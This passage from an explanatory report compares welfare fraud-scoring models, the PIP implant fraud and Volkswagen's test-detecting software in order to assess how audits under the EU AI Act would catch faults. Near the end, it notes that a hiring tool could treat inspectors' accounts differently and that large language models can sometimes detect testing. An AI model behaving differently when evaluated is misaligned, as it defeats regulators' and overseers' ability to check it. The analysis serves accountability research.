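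The two sides also calculate the score's share of checks from different totals. The agency says that the score accounts for less than 1% of its 31.5 million checks, but most of those are automatic comparisons of data. The score accounted for about 160,000, or 6.5%, of the 2.5 million checks in which staff examined documents or visited people.

The legal dispute is partly about how the agency may use the variables. The agency argues that it needs facts such as family situation to calculate benefits. The campaigners accept this but say that using the same facts to decide whom to investigate is discrimination if a protected trait raises the score. They also cite the EU Court's 2023 ruling on credit scores to argue that the score itself is an automated decision under data protection law. The agency answers that officials decide whether to investigate, and that any other method, including random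 selection, would also put more pressure on some groups than on others. Minutes of the ethics committee, published by the CNAF (2025), record a warning that a debate about random checks will be hard to avoid.

The written phase was due to close at the end of January 2026, and the campaigners expected a hearing in the spring. They want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice. There is no sign of a ruling as of early December 2026.

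An Annex IV file would have had to explain the model's logic and the relevance of its parameters, which covers much of what the campaigners spent years requesting. But the agency might not have to write one, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system treat some uses of logistic regression as too basic to qualify. The agency's model learned its weights from past cases, which suggests that it does qualify, but the agency could still argue that it doesn't.

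### The Swedish Social Insurance Agency

Sweden has one of the world's oldest traditions of public access to official documents. But its Social Insurance Agency refused to give Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet information about a model that scored parents who claimed a benefit for staying home with a sick child. The agency argued that disclosure would help people avoid detection.

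The reporters obtained an unpublished data set from another source, the agency's supervising inspectorate, which had collected data for a report in 2018. The data set covered about 6,000 people whose claims the agency had investigated in 2017. The model had selected around 5,000 of them, and the agency had picked the rest at random.

In Sweden, the reporters had the results of investigations but not the model, whereas in Rotterdam they had the model but didn't know who had broken the rules. The random group let them estimate how often women and men made mistakes in their claims, so they could check whether the model selected women and men in the same proportions. Their investigation, published in November 2024, found that the model disproportionately selected women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a university degree, and that it wrongly flagged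 them more often.

A random sample of about 1,000 people gives only rough figures for smaller groups within it. If it included 200 people with a particular background and 20 of them had made a mistake, the true share for that background could be anywhere from about 6% to 14%. The data also couldn't show which inputs caused the skew, or whether the 2024 model still behaved like the 2017 model.

The inspectorate had concluded in 2018 that the model did not treat people equally, but the agency rejected the analysis. After the investigation, Amnesty International called on the agency to stop using the system. The agency maintained that it followed the law and that people entitled to the benefit would still receive it.

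A file under the AI Act should contain results for the groups on which the provider intends to use the system, so an authority could have compared those results with the inspectorate's analysis. The public probably would not have seen the file, because the agency could have withheld it for the same reason as the model, even though publishing error rates for women and men would not help anyone cheat.

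### Breast implants that did not match their file

Unlike the four welfare agencies, which did not have to convince an outside assessor before using their models, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) needed outside approval for its silicone breast implants. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland approved the company's quality system and the implants' design, and the implants then carried the CE mark.

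The file described implants filled with medical-grade silicone. PIP filled most of them with a cheaper gel that it mixed itself and that was not approved for implants. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and PIP's founder later told police that staff hid the evidence before each visit. Surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures, and in March 2010 inspectors from the French medicines regulator found the gel at the factory. By then some 300,000 women worldwide had the implants. A French court sentenced the founder to four years in prison.

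One of the women, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany. She argued that it would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at delivery notes and invoices, because PIP had bought far too little approved silicone for the number of implants it sold. The German court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required of a notified body.

In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, decided on 16 February 2017, the Court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a company's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to do its job. The Court also held that whether patients could claim compensation from a notified body depended on national law. A Paris appeal court later found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

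Under the ruling, a notified body must investigate further once it has evidence of a mismatch, but it may never get that evidence if it sees only what the company has prepared. The EU's current medical device law, adopted a few weeks after the ruling, addresses this by requiring notified bodies to visit manufacturers without notice at least once every five years and to test samples to check that they match the technical documentation. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry out periodic audits and allows them to run further tests, but it does not require any of the audits to be unannounced.

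The mismatch is easier to create in software. PIP had to buy, store and hide barrels of the wrong material, while the Vienna company could switch its CV tool to a cheaper language model by changing one line of configuration, then change it back before an inspection. The mismatch could also arise without any intent to deceive, as in the career-gap example.

Software can also be easier to check than implants. An inspector can't open every implant, but can run a thousand test CVs through the live tool in an afternoon. Schmitt's idea of checking invoices also works for software, since the model maker's bills would normally show which model the company had paid for. But surgeons could still remove and analyse an implant years later, while there may be nothing left to examine once a company has deleted an old version of its software.

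The PIP case differs in that it involved a notified body, which most Annex III systems will never have. The hiring tool's provider is therefore not even subject to the check that failed in the PIP case.

### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars matched their approval results whenever an official laboratory tested them. Their software used signals such as steering wheel position and speed pattern to recognise the standard test, in which the wheels turn on rollers and nobody steers. It ran the pollution controls at full strength during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

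Engineers at West Virginia University found the gap without any special right of access. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, paid them to measure diesel cars on American roads, partly because it hoped to show that the cars were cleaner than European ones. The engineers put portable measuring equipment in the back of three cars and drove them through cities, over hills and, in one case, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back.

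Their 2014 report found that, on the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW generally stayed within the limit, which showed that the equipment worked and that a diesel car could pass on the road. Both Volkswagens had passed in a laboratory.

The report did not show why the cars polluted more on the road than in laboratory tests. American regulators spent more than a year questioning Volkswagen, which blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update that did little. In September 2015, while regulators were refusing to approve its new models, the company admitted that it had used software to cheat on emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

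Volkswagen's file would not have revealed the test-detecting software to outsiders, because the company left it out, although American law required it to disclose any software that reduced the pollution controls in normal driving. Reading the code might have revealed it, but only to someone with a good idea of what to look for. Contag, Levchenko and colleagues analysed the engine software for *How They Did It* (2017) and found that documents described the test-detecting part as an acoustic function.

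The EU already had plans for road tests and introduced them for new types of car in 2017. Since September 2020, member states must also check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new ones registered in the previous year. The European Commission can test cars itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. The AI Act gives authorities comparable powers to test AI systems but sets no minimum number of tests, so an authority could comply for years without testing any hiring tools.

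Software can recognise a test, as Volkswagen's did. A provider could have its hiring tool treat an authority's accounts more carefully than others, which is one reason for inspectors to use a cover identity. Large language models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, although no engineer programmed them to, so there may be no responsible line of code to find and nobody to prosecute.

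The parallel is weaker when it comes to measurement. The engineers could hire a car, and the law set a limit in grams per mile. A researcher may not be able to buy access to a hiring tool, because vendors can choose their customers and forbid testing in their contracts. Even with an account, the researcher would have to decide how large a difference between men's and women's scores is too large. An outsider can still copy the experiment's design, which compares two products in realistic use and checks both against their official results.

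### The cases nobody hears about

These six cases became public because someone found a problem. A newsroom that spends eight months on a model and finds nothing wrong is unlikely to publish a long article, and people don't sue over an implant that matches its file. The cases therefore can't show what share of welfare models discriminate or how often notified bodies miss a fraud.

Uneven access to records further biases the sample of systems that outsiders can examine. Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities to release its model, and *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) stresses that even there officials sent key information by accident. If reporters ask about 40 systems, get enough material to test three, and find bias in all three, the other 37 might be worse, because their owners have something to hide, or better, because their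 owners are cautious about privacy in general. Lighthouse Reports thought Amsterdam had been so open because it had worked hard on fairness, which is weak evidence, from a single city, that willingness to disclose is related to quality.

The European Commission can fine an AI laboratory that ignores the requests it sent in 2026, but none of these outsiders could have fined anyone for refusing. Regulators with such powers could check systems chosen at random and publish the results whether or not they found a fault. Until they do, these cases are better evidence of how people discover faults than of how common faults are.

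| Case | What outsiders obtained | By what right | What it showed | Would the AI Act's file have shown it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | Code, model, training data without outcomes | Freedom of information, plus an accident | Gender, language and other traits raised scores | Partly; the city's unused bias script omitted language |
| Amsterdam | Code, model versions, totals by group | Freedom of information and cooperation | Bias reversed direction in the pilot | Not before the pilot; an updated file should |
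| French CNAF | Old and new code, internal study | Access law, voluntary publication, committee seats | People on certain benefits over-represented in top scores | Largely, if the Act covers the model |
| Swedish agency | Results of about 6,000 investigations | Inspectorate's data, after the agency refused | Women, migrants and poorer people selected too often | Perhaps, but probably only to an authority |
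| PIP implants | Unapproved silicone at the factory | Regulator's inspection | Product differed from its approved file | No; the file described a different product |
| Volkswagen | Emissions measured on the road | None needed | Cars that passed in the laboratory far exceeded the limit | No; the maker concealed the software |
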